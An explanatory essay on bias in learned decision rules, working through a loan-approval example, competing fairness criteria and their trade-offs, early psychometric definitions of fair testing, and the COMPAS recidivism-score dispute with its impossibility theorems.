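# Fitting historical data and avoiding bias in learned decision rules

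## What a learned decision rule is and how bias can be defined

A decision rule is a procedure that turns what an institution knows about a person into a decision, such as approving or rejecting a loan. Officials and managers have long written such rules by hand. To produce a learned decision rule, an algorithm searches a family of possible rules for the one that best fits past records, and the institution then applies that rule to new people. But if loan officers used to turn down good applicants from one neighbourhood, or if one group earned less for reasons that no bank controlled, a rule that fits the records well will tend to repeat the pattern. Test designers since the 1960s, and computer scientists more recently, have studied whether "free of bias" can be defined precisely enough for an algorithm to satisfy the definition while also fitting the data.

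### From records to decisions

Each row of the records describes one person. It contains the person's features, X (income, debts, years in the current job), and a label, Y, which is the outcome recorded afterwards (1 if the borrower repaid, 0 if not). It often also contains a sensitive attribute, S, such as race, sex or nationality, on which decisions should not unfairly depend. The algorithm trains the rule to predict the recorded label. The true target, which is the outcome the decision-maker cares about, may be different, and the records usually don't include it.

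From the features the rule computes a score, R, typically an estimate of the probability that Y = 1. The bank compares the score with a threshold and approves (D = 1) everyone who reaches it. Training means looking for the rule h with the lowest average loss on the n past cases:

L(h) = (1/n) × Σ loss(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the best threshold is ½, which means approving anyone who is more likely to repay than to default. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) starts from this textbook result and a related one for the lowest error rate any rule can reach. If p is a person's true probability of repaying, the lowest error rate is the average, over everyone, of the smaller of p and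 1 − p.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants in two groups of 500. "High" applicants repay with probability 0.8 and "low" ones with probability 0.2.

| | High applicants | Low applicants | Expected to repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 100 | 340 (68%) |
| Group B | 200 | 300 | 220 (44%) |

The bank approves the high applicants and refuses the low ones. Of the 600 it approves, 480 repay, and of the 400 it refuses, 320 would have defaulted. It therefore makes 800 right decisions in 1,000, an accuracy of 80%. No rule can be more accurate, because approving or refusing any applicant has at least a 20% chance of being wrong. The same rule approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B.

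### What would count as bias

Whether the bank's rule is biased depends on how bias is defined. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2024) adopts the philosopher Thomas Kelly's definition, on which bias is the violation of some symmetry standard that matters in the context. The definition is deliberately neutral (a loaded coin is biased but wrongs nobody), so showing that a particular asymmetry is objectionable takes a further argument. The paper distinguishes error biases, where a model misrepresents the world, from inequality biases, where people in different groups fare differently, and process biases, where reasoning departs from some ideal procedure. The bank's rule makes no error that a better rule could avoid, and any complaint against it would concern inequality.

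A bias criterion expresses such a complaint as a mathematical condition. Each group criterion requires a particular rate to be the same in every group. The last two columns below give the rates for the rule that approves the high applicants.

| Criterion | Must be equal across groups | In symbols | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity (statistical parity) | Approval rate | P(D = 1 ∣ S) | 80% | 40% |
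| Equal opportunity | Approval rate among those who repay (true positive rate) | P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 1, S) | 94% | 73% |
| Equalized odds | The rate above, and also the approval rate among those who default (false positive rate) | P(D = 1 ∣ Y = y, S) for y = 1 and y = 0 | 94%, 50% | 73%, 14% |
| Predictive parity | Repayment rate among those approved | P(Y = 1 ∣ D = 1, S) | 80% | 80% |
| Calibration | Repayment rate at each score r | P(Y = 1 ∣ R = r, S) for every r | 80%, 20% | 80%, 20% |

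The rule satisfies predictive parity and calibration exactly but fails the other three criteria by wide margins. This happens because the base rate, the share of a group that has the predicted outcome, is 68% in A and 44% in B. Whenever base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, the criteria cannot all hold, a conflict made widely known by the dispute over the COMPAS risk score.

Each criterion also has a weakness. Demographic parity does not take repayment into account, so a bank could satisfy it by selecting carefully in one group and at random in the other, at the same rate. Equal opportunity and equalized odds treat the recorded label as the measure of merit, which doesn't help if the label is itself unjust. An accurate score tends to be calibrated already, at least where the features reveal group membership well enough, so a bank that promises calibration may be promising little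 more than accuracy.

De Bodt, Mulders and colleagues list nineteen notions of fairness in *Fairness in machine learning*. Instead of comparing group rates, some of these compare individuals or ask whether a decision would change if the person belonged to a different group. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) judge in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* that demographic parity, equalized odds, equal opportunity and predictive parity remain the most widely used group criteria.

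### Why deleting the sensitive attribute does not help much

Deleting the column for S would not close the 40-percentage-point gap in the example, because the rule already uses only whether an applicant is high or low.

Real records make matters worse because they contain proxies, which are permitted features that carry information about the sensitive attribute. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a bank whose twenty years of training data contain nothing about skin colour. The system detects that people in one postcode often defaulted, and the bank rejects applicants from there. If the postcode correlates with racial origin, the bank harms people of that origin through a criterion that looks neutral. A proxy can also be a combination of features. A name on a résumé can reveal gender, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*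 (2025) points out that a browsing history can too. Each page visit reveals little, but hundreds of them together allow a good guess.

To decide when a feature counts as a proxy, Nirek Sharma (2026), an employee of the lender Upstart, starts from "proxy capacity" in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*. This is the extent to which someone could reconstruct the protected attribute from the feature. An average measure such as correlation can miss a proxy, because a feature may reveal nothing about most people's group membership and yet have one value that only members of a certain group take. A flexible model can treat exactly those people differently. Sharma therefore looks at a feature's most revealing value or range of values.

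Even then, a fixed cut-off is a poor test because it would protect the smallest groups least. Take the rule "flag the feature if some value makes membership at least 95% likely". For a group that makes up half the population, the evidence must multiply the odds of membership by 19 to meet the cut-off. For a group that makes up 3%, the factor is about 614, and for a majority of 80% it is only 4.75. Nirek Sharma instead fixes the factor and lets the cut-off vary with the size of the group.

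Deleting group membership from the inputs also leaves the gap in approval rates in place and lowers the accuracy a bank can achieve if it closes that gap. Suppose the bank in the loan example wants equal approval rates but can't use group membership. It must then treat all high-scoring applicants alike and all low-scoring applicants alike. Since A has more high-scoring applicants, the approval rates can match only if the bank approves high and low scorers at the same rate, which means ignoring the score. Its most accurate option is then to approve everyone, which gives 56% accuracy. A bank that can use group membership can equalize approval rates with 68% accuracy, but US lending law restricts the use of protected attributes in issuing decisions, so this option may not be available.

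### Constraint, penalty and the price of a gap

There are two standard ways to give an optimiser a bias criterion. Write gap(h) for the difference between the groups' approval rates under rule h. The constraint form sets a limit δ that the optimiser may not exceed:

minimise L(h) subject to gap(h) ≤ δ

The penalty form adds the violation to the objective, multiplied by a weight λ:

minimise L(h) + λ × gap(h)

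Under the strictest constraint, δ = 0, the bank can raise B's approval rate to 80% by approving 200 of B's low applicants. It can't tell these applicants apart, so it has to choose them at random. Each approval is right with probability 0.2, whereas a refusal would have been right with probability 0.8, so the bank makes 200 × 0.6 = 120 fewer right decisions on average. Alternatively, it can lower A's rate to 40% by refusing 200 of A's high applicants, which also reduces the number of right decisions by 120 on average. Accuracy falls to 68% either way.

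| | Approve the high applicants | Also approve 200 low in B | Refuse 200 high in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, A and B | 80%, 40% | 80%, 80% | 40%, 40% |
| Loans made | 600 | 800 | 400 |
| Borrowers who default | 120 | 280 | 80 |
| Good borrowers refused | 80 | 40 | 240 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 68% | 68% |

The two equal-rate rules score the same on the optimiser's objective, but applicants would care which one the bank used. Refusing 200 of A's high applicants is levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off while helping nobody. It is also the cheaper option when a default costs the bank more than refusing a good borrower, as is normal in lending. Approving more of B is not clearly beneficial either, since it raises defaults in that group from 40 to 200 in the example. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, warns that loans to people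 who cannot repay them can damage their credit scores and so widen the original disparity.

A looser limit on the gap reduces accuracy less. Each percentage point taken off the gap lowers accuracy by 0.3 points, so with δ = 0.1 the bank closes 30 of the 40 points and ends at 71%. Plotting the best accuracy for every δ gives the fairness–accuracy frontier, the set of rules whose accuracy cannot rise without worsening the bias criterion. In this example the frontier is a straight line. The bank can also choose a point on it by limiting how much accuracy it loses. *Fairness Constraints* (2015) proposes this approach, minimising the disparity subject to a cap on the extra loss, for businesses that could not accept whatever accuracy a parity constraint left them. If the bank lets its error rise from 20% to 26%, it could halve the gap to 20 points.

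With the penalty, the optimiser minimises error plus λ times the gap. The accuracy-maximising rule has error 0.20 and gap 0.4, so its total is 0.20 + 0.4λ. A parity rule has error 0.32 and no gap, so its total is 0.32. The two totals are equal at λ = 0.3. Below that value the optimiser leaves the whole gap, above it the optimiser removes the gap entirely, and at exactly 0.3 every rule along the frontier has the same total. λ is therefore the most extra error the bank will accept to remove one unit of gap.

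This matches a general result from Sharma and colleagues, who show that under demographic parity the best rule raises the favoured group's threshold from ½ to ½ + λ/(2 × group share) and lowers the other group's to ½ − λ/(2 × group share). With two equal groups, the thresholds are ½ + λ and ½ − λ. At λ = 0.3 they reach 0.8 and 0.2, the scores of A's high applicants and B's low ones, and until then moving the thresholds changes nobody's decision. The switch is sudden because there are only two scores. Sharma and colleagues assume that scores are spread continuously, so in their setting the gap shrinks gradually as λ grows.

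In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) object to fixed penalties mainly because choosing a penalty weight λ does not directly set the level of the gap. A regulator who wants the gap below 10 points can write δ = 0.1, but no λ in the loan example singles out that rule. The closest is λ = 0.3, where there is a tie. For convex problems (roughly, bowl-shaped ones, with no separate valleys), some λ puts the constrained solution among the minimisers. Neural network problems are rarely convex, and without convexity there may be no such λ. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate this by minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε between 0 and 1. The solution is the x at which sin x equals ε, but adding c × sin x to the objective never finds it. With c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. With c above 1, it jumps to 0, where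 cos x is larger than the limit requires.

Finding a workable penalty can also take repeated training. In one demonstration by Ramirez and colleagues, it took seven full runs to find one for a network required to have at least half its parameters at zero. They recommend algorithms that raise λ while the limit is broken and lower it when there is slack. Their argument from accountability seems to me more important for public decisions, because loosening δ visibly changes a stated requirement, whereas lowering λ can pass for routine tuning. As they acknowledge, these objections don't apply to penalties when the gap is a preference to weigh and there is no fixed limit.

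### Three places to intervene

Engineers can address bias in the data (pre-processing), during training (in-processing) or in the finished rule (post-processing). Benítez-Peña and colleagues cite a review of 341 studies that counted 123 publications on pre-processing, 212 on in-processing and 56 on post-processing (the counts overlap).

Bias can be addressed in the data before a rule is learned, by correcting labels, giving some rows more weight, or altering a proxy. Nirek Sharma gives the example of length of credit history, which helps predict repayment but also reveals age. Capping the value may hide age while keeping some of the predictive signal. Such changes work with any learning algorithm, but reweighting doesn't guarantee that the gap between groups under the learned rule will be any particular size.

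Methods that change the training put the criterion into the objective, as in the two forms above. The optimiser can then search for the best compromise directly, but this requires access to the training process and often a method built for one type of model.

Methods that adjust a finished rule keep the score but change how the bank uses it, for instance by setting a separate threshold for each group. They require no retraining, which matters when a bank has bought its score from someone else. However, group-specific thresholds require the bank to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision.

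### What a constraint must cost, and what it need not

Behind all talk of a trade-off stands one elementary fact. Fazelpour puts it in terms of sets. Let H be all the rules the optimiser may choose from and H′ those that satisfy the bias criterion. Since H′ is part of H,

min L(h) over H′ ≥ min L(h) over H

A binding constraint, one that the best unconstrained rule breaks, cannot improve the best achievable value of the quantity being optimised, because it only narrows the set of rules to choose from. How much it worsens that value depends on the data. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) attributes the size of the loss to how closely the probabilities of the target match those of the sensitive attribute. If A and B had contained the same mix of high and low applicants, parity would not have worsened the bank's best result.

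The inequality concerns only the minimum of one loss, on one set of data, with one label, so it does not imply that a fairer rule must be less accurate.

Making a decision rule more equal need not make it less accurate if the rule was not optimal. A bank with a crude score, for example, may find a rule that is both more accurate and more equal. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* about US property tax assessments, which they place well short of the best achievable combinations of accuracy and equality. Even near the optimum, there is often room to make a rule more equal. Many rules may have close to the lowest possible loss, and Fazelpour notes that they can differ substantially on fairness measures, so choosing the most equal of them adds almost nothing to the loss.

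The inequality does not cover new data. A rule can fit the quirks of its training records, and a constraint that prevents this may improve accuracy on new cases. *Proxy Fairness* (2018) reports that in the best cases fairness constraints slightly improved accuracy on test data. A rule can also meet a fairness criterion on its training data but fail it on new data. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, observe that existing methods lack formal guarantees that fairness reached in training will carry over to unseen cases.

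*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) shows that a rule that satisfies demographic parity in training can violate it in use simply because base rates have changed. A group's approval rate equals its true positive rate times its base rate, plus its false positive rate times one minus the base rate. For example, if B's repayment rate rises from 44% to 60%, while its repayers and its defaulters each look the way they did before, the version of the loan rule that approved 80% of both groups now approves 83% of B. The true and false positive rates don't change, so a rule that satisfied equalized odds in training would still satisfy it.

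The last gap in the inequality comes from the label. Loss on the recorded label is not loss on the true target, and when the two differ, a constraint can move a rule closer to the truth. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) shows how. Suppose an ideal rule would approve nine applicants from a disadvantaged group, of whom six repay and three default, but four of the six successes are missing from the records. The data then show two repayments and three defaults, so the optimiser minimises loss by refusing the whole group. An equal opportunity constraint prevents this, because a true positive rate of zero in one group would require zero in the other, where the records are sound and the loss would be large. The ideal rule still satisfies the constraint, since removing successes at random leaves the true positive rate among the remaining ones unchanged.

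Blum and Stangl prove that the constrained optimum on the spoiled data is then the best rule for the true population. The theorem assumes that the ideal rules approve the same share of each group and err equally often, that errors are spread evenly, that labels are not too noisy, and that the advantaged group is large enough. Demographic parity and equalized odds do not achieve this under such broad conditions. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) describes a similar result from simulations by Wick and colleagues, in which fairness and accuracy rose together once they measured accuracy against unbiased labels. The theorem does not cover the loan example, with base rates of 68% and 44%, unless faulty records produced the 44%. Further analysis of the same records could not settle whether they did.

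## Admission tests and the first bias term in an objective

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred universities that received federal money, and employers with at least 15 staff, from discriminating by race. Critics soon asked whether admission and hiring tests discriminated in this way, and psychometricians, who specialise in mental measurement, began to write formal definitions of a fair test. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, find parallels between the psychometricians' work from 1966 to 1976 and the machine-learning research on fairness that began around 2011.

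A test with a cut-off is a simple decision rule. Below, R is the test score, Y is the later performance the test should predict (usually college grades), and C is the applicant's group, coded 0 for the minority and 1 for the majority.

### Three definitions of fair selection

T. Anne Cleary worked at the Educational Testing Service, a US test developer. Her definition starts from a single straight line that predicts grades from scores for all students together:

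Ŷ = a + bR

In *Test Bias* (1966, usually cited in its 1968 journal version), Cleary called a test biased for members of a group if the errors Y − Ŷ are consistently above or below zero for them. A test is unbiased in this sense if each group's regression line coincides with the common one. If the lines differ, a college can still satisfy the definition by predicting from each group's own line and admitting the applicants with the highest predicted grades.

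Cleary applied the definition to the SAT at three racially integrated colleges. Few colleges recorded race, so at two of the three, judges classified students from identification photographs. At the two eastern colleges, the regression lines for Black and white students did not differ significantly. At the third, in the southwest, the common regression line predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned, which on this definition is a slight bias in their favour. Cleary noted that three colleges were too few for a general conclusion.

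Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test can pass this check and still shut out most of a group. If two groups differ more in test scores than in later performance, a common cut-off admits a smaller share of the lower-scoring group, relative to the other group, than the share who would succeed. He proposed that selection rates be proportional to success rates. With y\* as the lowest performance that counts as success and r_c as the cut-off for group c, his constant ratio condition is:

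P(R ≥ r_c ∣ C = c) / P(Y ≥ y\* ∣ C = c) is the same for every group

If 50% of one group and 80% of another would succeed, the selection rates should stand at 50 to 80.

Nancy Cole refined this in 1973. Cole, in *Bias in Selection*, argued that the person with a claim to fairness is the applicant who would succeed if admitted, and that this applicant's chances should not depend on group:

P(R ≥ r_c ∣ Y ≥ y\*, C = c) is the same for every group

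### Where the definitions disagree

Cole compared the definitions on invented admission problems. In one, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. Test scores and grades follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5 in both groups. The majority averages 0 on both measures, while the minority averages −1 on the test and −0.5 in grades. Success means a grade of at least 0, which 50% of the majority and 31% of the minority would reach. The predicted grade is half the test score in both groups, so the test is unbiased by Cleary's definition.

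| Definition | Cut-off, minority | Cut-off, majority | Minority admitted | Majority admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary | 0.71 | 0.71 | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Thorndike | 0.11 | 0.78 | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Cole | −0.02 | 0.81 | 16.4% | 20.9% |
| Darlington, with k = 0.5 (explained below) | −0.16 | 0.84 | 20% | 20% |

Under the first rule, the college admits about a tenth of the minority applicants who would succeed, but more than a third of the majority applicants who would. Under Cole's rule, it admits 32% of such applicants in both groups, and the expected number of successes among its 100 students falls only from about 76 to 75.

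The disagreement grows when the test predicts poorly for the minority. In another of Cole's problems, 15.9% of minority applicants could succeed, but the regression rule admits none of them. Giving applicants who would succeed the same chance of admission in both groups requires admitting 17%. When a test is weak, everyone's predicted grade is close to their group's average, so hardly anyone in a low-average group is predicted to do well. Cole thought the institution should bear the consequences of a weak test, because it can look for a better one and the applicant can't.

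Richard Darlington had shown in 1971 that such conflicts follow from the definitions themselves. He restated the definitions as conditions on correlations, writing ρ_CR for the correlation between group and test score, and so on. Hutchinson and Mitchell add that the first and third conditions are equivalent to the original definitions only if the variables are jointly normal. The last column gives the value of ρ_CR that counts as fair when ρ_CY is 0.2 and ρ_RY is 0.5.

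| Condition | Meaning | Fair ρ_CR |
|---|---|---|
| (1) ρ_CR = ρ_CY / ρ_RY | Cleary: at a given score, group says nothing more about performance | 0.4 |
| (2) ρ_CR = ρ_CY | Thorndike: the test separates the groups as much as performance does | 0.2 |
| (3) ρ_CR = ρ_CY × ρ_RY | At a given performance, group says nothing more about the score | 0.1 |
| (4) ρ_CR = 0 | Score and group are uncorrelated | 0 |

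The first three agree only if the test predicts perfectly (ρ_RY = 1) or the groups perform equally well (ρ_CY = 0). Oddly, under condition (1), the worse a test predicts, the more it may correlate with group and still count as fair. Thorndike's condition lies midway between (1) and (3), but Darlington did not expect it to settle anything, since psychometricians were "not in the habit of agreeing on important definitions or theorems by compromise".

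### Darlington's adjusted criterion

Darlington rejected all four conditions. He urged his colleagues to ask whether a test was "culturally optimum" instead of whether it was culturally fair, and he divided this into two questions. The first is how much performance an institution should give up to select more members of a group, which is a matter of policy. The second is how well the test predicts performance after the measure of performance has been adjusted to reflect that policy, which is a factual question a statistician can answer.

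An adjusted criterion, Y − kC, joins them. C is 1 for the majority and 0 for the minority, so the formula subtracts k from the performance of every majority member and leaves minority performance unchanged. The value of k is in the same units as Y. If Y is a grade average and k is 0.3, the college regards a minority student who will earn 2.7 as just as desirable as a majority student who will earn 3.0. If k is 0, the college has no preference between the groups.

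Cole spells out the procedure. Once the institution has set k, the statistician replaces Y with Y − kC in the past records and fits an equation that uses both score and group:

predicted (Y − kC) = a + dR + eC

The college then admits the applicants with the highest predictions. Since eC shifts every majority prediction by e, the majority cut-off differs from the minority one by −e/d. In the example above, k = 0.5 gives d = 0.5 and e = −0.5, so majority applicants need one more point on the test (0.84 against −0.16). At those cut-offs the predicted grades are 0.42 and −0.08, which differ by k.

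Adding up the adjusted criterion over everyone admitted shows why this is an early bias term in an objective:

Σ(Y − kC) = ΣY − k × (number of majority students admitted)

The number of places is fixed, so one majority student fewer means one minority student more. Maximising the sum is therefore the same as maximising

ΣY + k × (number of minority students admitted)

The first term rewards performance, and the second rewards admitting more minority students. The weight k is the most total performance the college will give up to admit one more minority student. It plays the same role as the penalty weight λ in a modern training objective.

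The same structure appears when an institution chooses between tests. Darlington's optimum test is the one that correlates most strongly with Y − kC. Written out, and leaving aside a factor that is the same for every test, that correlation is

ρ_RY − k × (σ_C / σ_Y) × ρ_CR

where σ_C and σ_Y are standard deviations. This is predictive accuracy minus a weighted measure of how far the test separates the groups. Suppose the groups are equally large (σ_C = 0.5) and σ_Y is 1. One test has a correlation of 0.50 with performance and 0.40 with group, and a rival has 0.45 and 0.10. At k = 0 the first test is better. At k = 0.5 it scores 0.40 and the rival 0.425, so the institution should switch. The changeover comes at k = ⅓.

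Unlike a penalty on the gap between groups, though, Darlington's term does not shrink as the gap closes. In a problem where Cole's other rules all admit 20% of each group, k = 0.5 admits 46% of the minority and 13.6% of the majority. A given k also does not guarantee any particular admission rate. The rates in the earlier example were equal only because k = 0.5 happened to offset the difference in average scores.

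An institution cannot determine k from its records, but it can use them to estimate the effects of a given value. In the example, moving from 0 to 0.5 raises the number of minority students from 4 or 5 to 20 and lowers the expected number of successes from about 76 to about 74. The institution must decide whether that is a good exchange, and Darlington wanted it to do so openly. It can also use k to correct a biased measure of performance. Thorndike had complained that the whole discussion assumed a "perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased" measure. If graders mark minority students 0.2 points too low, k = 0.2 restores the true ranking, and evidence about grading should determine that part of k. The formula is the same whether k reflects the institution's preference or corrects biased grades, so to be fully open the institution must publish its reasons for k along with the value.

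Cole objected that the method builds in favouritism and may lead institutions to overlook performance, which matters where failure harms the person admitted. This objection seems to apply better to quotas. An institution must fill a quota however much performance falls, whereas under Y − kC every point of performance still counts and the preference can offset a performance difference of at most k.

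### Petersen and Novick's criticism

In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to fair selection. In the lead article, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick criticised the definitions of fair selection that equalise a ratio or a probability across groups. Su's doctoral dissertation, *A Decision Theory Approach to the Problem of Fair Selection* (1976), reports three of their objections to Thorndike and Cole.

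One objection is that the definitions contradict themselves. If it is fair to select people in proportion to those who would succeed, it should also be fair to reject people in proportion to those who would fail. Thorndike's rule in the example meets the first condition but not the second. It rejects 87% of the minority, of whom 69% would fail, and 78% of the majority, of whom 50% would fail, so the ratios of rejections to expected failures are 1.25 and 1.57. Both conditions can hold only if the groups have equal success rates or the college admits each group at exactly its success rate. This objection damages Thorndike's definition more than Cole's. The converse of Cole's condition is that people who would fail have equal chances of rejection. Petersen and Novick thought that her condition and its converse could both hold only if success rates were equal, but Hutchinson and Mitchell point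 out that this is wrong.

They also argued that the two definitions rest on the wrong conditional probability. A college knows an applicant's score and has to estimate success, while Cole's formula takes success as given and computes a probability for the score. Lastly, the definitions can work against a minority. Where Japanese or Chinese Americans outscore the white majority, both rules give the majority the lower cut-off. That is a fault if the purpose is to compensate minorities, but Cole had promised applicants who would succeed an equal chance of admission, whatever their group.

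Another weakness of Thorndike's standard is that its result depends on the pass mark, y\*. *A Note on the Determination of “Acceptable” Performance in Thorndike’s Standard* shows that, under the usual assumptions about the distributions, for any disparity in selection there is a pass mark that makes it consistent with Thorndike's ratio. In the example, raising the pass mark from 0 to 1 cuts the minority's fair admission rate from 13.3% to 9.5%, and lowering it from 0 to −1 raises the rate to 17%.

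Petersen and Novick's alternative was to treat selection as a decision problem. An applicant can be admitted and succeed, be admitted and fail, be rejected though able to succeed, or be rejected and spared a failure. The institution assigns a utility U to each outcome, separately for each group if it wishes, and chooses the cut-offs with the highest expected utility. In Su's derivation, the best cut-offs make the net gain from admitting the last applicant equal in both groups. For an applicant with probability p of success, that gain is

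p × [U(admit, succeed) − U(reject, would succeed)] + (1 − p) × [U(admit, fail) − U(reject, would fail)]

Suppose a success is worth 1, a failure −1 and a rejection 0. Admitting an applicant with probability p of success then gives an expected gain of 2p − 1. If the college values a minority success at 1.5, the expected gain for a minority applicant is 2.5p − 1. When the last majority student admitted has a 70% chance of success, the expected gain is 0.4, and admitting a minority applicant with a 56% chance gives the same gain.

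With equal utilities for both groups, the formula reduces to the industrial psychologist Robert Guion's 1966 rule that people equally likely to succeed should be equally likely to be hired. Su also derived the utilities that the other definitions imply. Thorndike's and Cole's rules imply that the institution places more value on correct decisions, or on avoiding errors, in the group with lower average performance and poorer prediction. How much more depends on the data, so an institution that adopts such a rule accepts a set of values without knowing what they are.

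Darlington's k had already made one value explicit. The utilities do this for each kind of success and error, but they are harder to obtain. Su suggested that committees of faculty and students set them, but conceded that people find such judgements difficult and give inconsistent answers when asked again.

### Why the debate faded and what came back

Research on quantitative definitions of test fairness seems to have stopped almost immediately after the 1976 issue. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, the field had produced competing definitions and no clear grounds for preferring one, and its search for an unambiguous answer had moved away from what courts, politicians and the public needed. A November 1978 comparison of three fairness models, listed in the *Office of Aerospace Medicine Technical Reports* of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, concluded that the choice among them must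 remain subjective and depend on the testing agency's goals.

Test developers turned to the easier problem of bias in individual questions. They compared people of equal ability from different groups and looked for questions that one group answered correctly less often. They used the total test score as a proxy for ability, so they could run the check on data they already had.

Adjustment by group continued for a while in employment. In 1981 the US Employment Service began reporting each person's percentile within their own ethnic group, a practice known as race-norming. It did so without public debate, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned the practice after years of controversy. Darlington's method also treats equal scores differently by group, but it requires someone to state the size of the adjustment first.

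When computer scientists took up the subject decades later, they arrived at many of the same formulas. Hutchinson and Mitchell match them as follows.

| Early definition | Modern counterpart |
|---|---|
| Guion, 1966 | A special case of individual fairness (similar people receive similar treatment) |
| Cleary, 1966 | Calibration, if scores and performance are jointly normal |
| Darlington's condition (4), 1971 | Demographic parity, if score and group are jointly normal |
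| Cole, 1973 | Equal opportunity |
| Robert Linn, 1973: equal success rates among those selected | Predictive parity |
| Petersen and Novick, 1976: Cole's condition and its converse together | Equalized odds |
| Thorndike, 1971 | None |

Several early authors, including Linn, Petersen and Novick, wrote down criteria to explore them without recommending them. Darlington proved that his conditions conflict, anticipating the incompatibility theorems that followed the COMPAS dispute of 2016.

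## The COMPAS risk score and criteria that cannot all hold

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe, bases it on 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Northpointe does not disclose the calculation. Scores run from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

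### ProPublica's charge and Northpointe's reply

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (May 2016) covers Broward County, Florida, which uses COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed there in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 pretrial cases and matched them to court and jail records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and some municipal violations. They had two years of information on 7,214 people, and the table covers the Black and white defendants among them. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

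Here the positive prediction is the unfavourable one. A false positive is someone with a medium or high score who does not reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Medium or high score | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Medium or high score, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Low score, among those who reoffended (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
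| Reoffended, among those with a medium or high score (positive predictive value, PPV) | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to have a low score. ProPublica also found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal histories and the same later conduct. It concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants.

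Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfies predictive parity, because Black and white defendants with a medium or high score are about equally likely to reoffend. Other critics of ProPublica found that the score was calibrated. For example, *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) reported that 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended. Some critics also thought ProPublica's cut-off was too low. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) confirmed that COMPAS was roughly calibrated and met predictive parity, but found that error rates still differed between the groups at higher cut-offs.

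ProPublica and Northpointe both had correct figures. ProPublica tested equalized odds by measuring how many of the people who did not reoffend COMPAS had flagged, while Northpointe tested predictive parity by measuring how many of the people COMPAS had flagged reoffended.

### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova showed that a rule with equal PPVs will usually have unequal error rates if the base rates differ. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The rule correctly flags N × p × TPR of them, where TPR is the true positive rate, and wrongly flags N × (1 − p) × FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. Since PPV is the share of flags that are right, the ratio of wrong flags to right ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV:

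[(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × TPR] = (1 − PPV) / PPV

Solving for the false positive rate gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

In the loan example, where a positive prediction means approval, PPV is 80% in both groups, so the middle factor is 0.25 for each. Group A has a base rate of 68% and a true positive rate of 94.1%, which gives 2.125 × 0.25 × 0.941 = 50%. Group B has a base rate of 44% and a true positive rate of 72.7%, which gives 0.786 × 0.25 × 0.727 = 14.3%. These match the false positive rates found earlier by counting.

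If two groups have the same PPV and the same true positive rate, their false positive rates must differ by the ratio of their odds of reoffending, p/(1 − p). In Broward County these odds were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, a ratio of 1.63. The false positive rates differed by a larger factor, 1.91, mainly because COMPAS flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones. The slightly higher PPV for Black defendants offset part of this. The base rates made some imbalance unavoidable, but it did not have to be in the false positive rates. A rule with equal PPVs could have had equal false positive rates if it had flagged a much smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

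The criteria can all hold in one degenerate case, when a rule never flags anyone wrongly. Its PPV is then 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group, and its true positive rates can also be equal.

### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for the scores themselves, before anyone applies a threshold. They assume that each person has a set of features and that the share of people with those features who will reoffend is known. Group membership adds no further information once the features are known, which is a harmless assumption because the features may reveal the group completely. The score sorts people into bins, at random if necessary, and gives each bin a probability. They then ask for three things:

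- **Calibration within groups:** among the members of each group with score v, a share v reoffends.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that all three can hold only if the features allow perfect prediction or the two groups have equal base rates.

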